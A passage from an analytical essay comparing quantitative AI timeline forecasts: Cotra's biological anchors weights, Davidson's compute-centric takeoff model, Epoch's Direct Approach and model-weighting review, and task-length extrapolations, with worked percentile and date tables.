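The best argument for a single distribution is that Cotra's mixture already looks like one. A bell curve with the same mean and variance as the simplified mixture has nearly the same percentiles when they are expressed as exponents.

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six hypotheses | 29.2 | 34.4 | 40.3 |
| One bell curve | 29.1 | 34.6 | 40.0 |

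In the invented example at the start, with two narrow hypotheses far apart, the mixture and the single curve gave completely different forecasts. With six wide, overlapping hypotheses, the forecasts are almost the same. They stay close even if a large training run fails to produce transformative AI. If 1e31 FLOP turns out not to be enough, the median rises to about 35.5 for the mixture and 35.6 for the single curve. The single curve needs two numbers instead of six weights and six medians, and its author can't count medium horizons twice.

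Evidence about the amount of computation can't do much to separate the overlapping hypotheses either. If developers learned that the 2020 requirement was exactly 1e33 FLOP, the rescaled weights on the short-horizon, genome and medium-horizon hypotheses would rise from 22%, 11% and 33% to 28%, 19% and 48%. This update would nearly eliminate the other three hypotheses but leave these three in roughly the same proportions as before.

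The best argument for separately named hypotheses is that people can disagree about a mechanism and test it. Cotra's imagined puzzle-game experiment, for example, would give direct evidence about horizon length. If the result were three times as likely under short horizons as under any other hypothesis, Bayes' rule would raise the short-horizon weight from 22% to 46% and lower the median requirement from 34.4 to 33.0. Someone with only a single bell curve would have to guess how far to move it in response to the same result.

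Named hypotheses also help a forecaster predict things other than the compute requirement. If transformative AI needs a lot of computation because it must learn over long horizons, then AI trained on short horizons might automate many jobs long before transformative AI arrives. That doesn't follow if the requirement is high because brains compute faster than people think. A single distribution over the requirement doesn't distinguish between these cases.

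I find the argument for named hypotheses stronger when the names mark different claims about learning than when they mark horizon classes. A forecaster could keep lifetime and evolution as separate hypotheses and put one continuous distribution on H. But the advantage of naming hypotheses depends on somebody running experiments like the puzzle game.

### Davidson's model

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) presented the first major model to build on Cotra's, and it used a single distribution for the compute requirement. Davidson estimated how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them.

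At each step, his simulation converts the effective compute of the largest training run into the share of tasks AI can do. The AI then speeds up research on software and chips and raises economic output, all of which increases effective compute. He ran the simulation 10,000 times, drawing different inputs each time.

Davidson based his compute requirement on Cotra's best-guess distribution. He moved it up by one order of magnitude, because he was forecasting a more demanding event, and lowered from 10% to 4% the chance that even evolution's computation would be insufficient. Her weights therefore affect his model only through the shape of the distribution. A user who thinks 15% is too much weight for the long-horizon hypothesis has to return to her report to change it.

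For most other inputs, Davidson chose a conservative, a best-guess and an aggressive value. He put half the probability between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value. This partly answers Hobbhahn's complaint that Cotra gave each growth rate a single value, although the ranges still rest on Davidson's judgement.

His main new judgement is the effective FLOP gap, which is how much more effective compute it takes to automate all cognitive tasks than to automate 20% of them. His best guess is four orders of magnitude, with anything from one to eight plausible. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggest about two, and the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 suggests about five. The gap would be more than five orders of magnitude if short-horizon training could automate 20% of tasks but the rest needed long horizons.

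Davidson also correlated his inputs. He linked high requirements to wide gaps, partly because long-horizon training would cause both, and chose the strength of the link by judgement. He thought he had probably made the correlations too strong, which would make extreme outcomes too common. These choices matter because, for a given requirement, a wider gap brings full automation sooner. Weaker AI arrives earlier and has more time to speed up research.

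The table compares his best-guess dates with Cotra's for three requirements.

| FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms | Effective FLOP gap (orders of magnitude) | Cotra's model | Davidson's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e33 | 3 | 2043 | 2038 |
| 1e36 | 4 | 2050 | 2044 |
| 1e39 | 6 | 2062 | 2050 |

Raising the compute requirement by six orders of magnitude delays Cotra's date by 19 years and Davidson's by 12. The requirement matters less in Davidson's model because AI speeds up its own development before the requirement is met, and because he widened the gap as the requirement rose.

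The compute requirement still matters a great deal. When Davidson replaced Cotra's distribution with one centred on 1e31 FLOP, his median date for full automation moved from 2043 to about 2034. When he varied the inputs one at a time, the requirement had the largest effect on the length of the takeoff, followed by the FLOP gap. Davidson's model has no weights on anchors, but its most influential input still reflects the judgements that Cotra expressed as weights.

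Davidson and Cotra forecast different events. Under Davidson's definition, AI could "readily" automate a task if companies would find it profitable to make the necessary changes and could make them within a year. There must also be enough computation to run all the copies, but the AI doesn't have to have been deployed. Davidson considers this a higher bar than Cotra's transformative AI, so the ten-year gap between his median of 2043 and her median of 2053 understates how much earlier his model's forecast is.

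### Lengths of text and lengths of tasks

Other modellers dropped the biological quantities. In 2023, Epoch published the Direct Approach, which estimates the compute requirement from scaling laws. *Timelines to Transformative AI*, which compares recent predictions, uses Cotra's model and an Epoch model as its two examples of quantitative forecasts.

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, or token. As training computation increases, the loss falls towards a floor set by the unpredictability of the text. Its distance above the floor, d, is also the average evidence per token that an ideal judge gets for telling the model's writing from a person's, so a judge who needs total evidence E must read about E/d tokens. The forecaster chooses a length, such as that of a scientific paper, at which a model that can still fool the judge could presumably do the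 work, then uses the scaling law relating loss to computation to estimate the computation needed. This estimate is meant as an upper bound, because a model could do useful research without writing exactly as people do.

Judgement now enters largely through that choice of length and an allowance for human judges being worse than ideal ones, rather than through Cotra's horizon weights. Suppose d halves with every tenfold increase in computation. Making the text ten times longer then takes 3.3 orders of magnitude more computation, whereas a tenfold longer horizon in Cotra's formula takes only one. The method avoids biological comparisons, but under this assumption it is more sensitive to its measure of length than Cotra's was.

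The AI Futures Project's models use a different kind of length, the length of tasks AI can complete. They extrapolate METR's measurements of this length, forecast when AI will be able to automate the coding in AI research, and then simulate how much faster research goes after that. The 2025 version, published with the scenario *AI 2027*, had a second method, which added up the time needed to get from good benchmark scores to real engineering work. By 2026, the group had moved to a single model with sampled inputs.

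Here the forecaster has to judge what task length is enough and what shape the trend has. Astral Codex Ten reports a range from a few weeks to a few months, which is a factor of about five, or 2.3 doublings. If task lengths double every six months (again an assumed rate), that range spans a little over a year. However, Astral Codex Ten warns that the necessary length might look totally different on METR's graph, which doesn't translate perfectly into real work. If the true threshold were a hundred times longer on METR's scale, the delay would be more than three years. It would be shorter if each doubling came faster than the last.

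This approach doesn't require an estimate of the computation a brain performs, but the forecaster has to assume that a trend in test results measures the ability that matters. The forecast event is also narrower than Cotra's, because AI could automate coding inside a few companies well before the world economy grows any faster.

### Weights on whole models

Epoch AI's 2023 review of timeline forecasts returned to explicit weights but applied them to whole models. Eight staff members each judged how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate, and Epoch averaged their answers.

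| Model | What it extrapolates | Average weight | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Training computation | 50% | 47% | 78% |
| Semi-informative priors | The record of failed attempts to build AI | 28% | 11% | 20% |
| Phase transitions | Past changes in how fast the economy grows | 16% | 8% | 21% |
| Insights | The rate of major discoveries | 3% | 8% | 15% |
| Whole brain emulation | Progress towards simulating a brain | 3% | 25% | 88% |

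The combined forecast is 27% by 2050 and 54% by 2100, with a median of 2089. It still includes Cotra's weights, but halves them, so the evolution hypothesis, for example, has an effective weight of 5%.

Individual staff members gave the biological anchors weights from 14% to 83%. Applying the full weights of the staff members at those two extremes to the published figures gives probabilities of about 16% and 41% by 2050. That 25-point range is wider than the changes from almost any reweighting of anchors considered so far, because the forecasts of the whole models differ so much. Changing Cotra's horizon weights only moves probability between curves that share most of their inputs.

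Epoch AI pools the models linearly, as Cotra did with her hypotheses, and justifies this by treating each weight as the probability that a model's assumptions hold. That is valid only if exactly one set of assumptions is true. Cotra's lifetime and evolution hypotheses come reasonably close to excluding each other, but whole models often don't. For example, the semi-informative priors model treats AI research as a long series of failed trials and estimates the chance that the next one succeeds. It doesn't contradict the biological anchors, though it doesn't use most of their inputs.

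Averaging the odds might work better for models that are partial views of the same question. Epoch AI used the geometric mean of odds for a separate group of forecasts by experts and forecasting teams, which gave a median of 2045. Applying that rule to the table's 2050 column, with the same weights, gives about 24%, compared with 29% for a straight weighted average. The review's 27% comes from curves fitted to each forecast. According to the review, its totals are even more sensitive to the method of combination than to the weights. That doesn't seem to hold for 2050, where the staff members' weights make a much larger difference, but it may hold for dates far in the future, where some of the models have very long tails.

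The table's rows also cover different events, which Epoch AI lists among its caveats. One row gives dates for a simulated human brain, and another for a change in how the economy grows, which might have nothing to do with AI. A forecaster can roughly correct for such differences between compute-based models. In Davidson's own table, the extra order of magnitude for his harder event corresponds to about two years. No comparable correction exists between a simulated brain and a growth rate, so the 27% by 2050 is not the probability of any single event.
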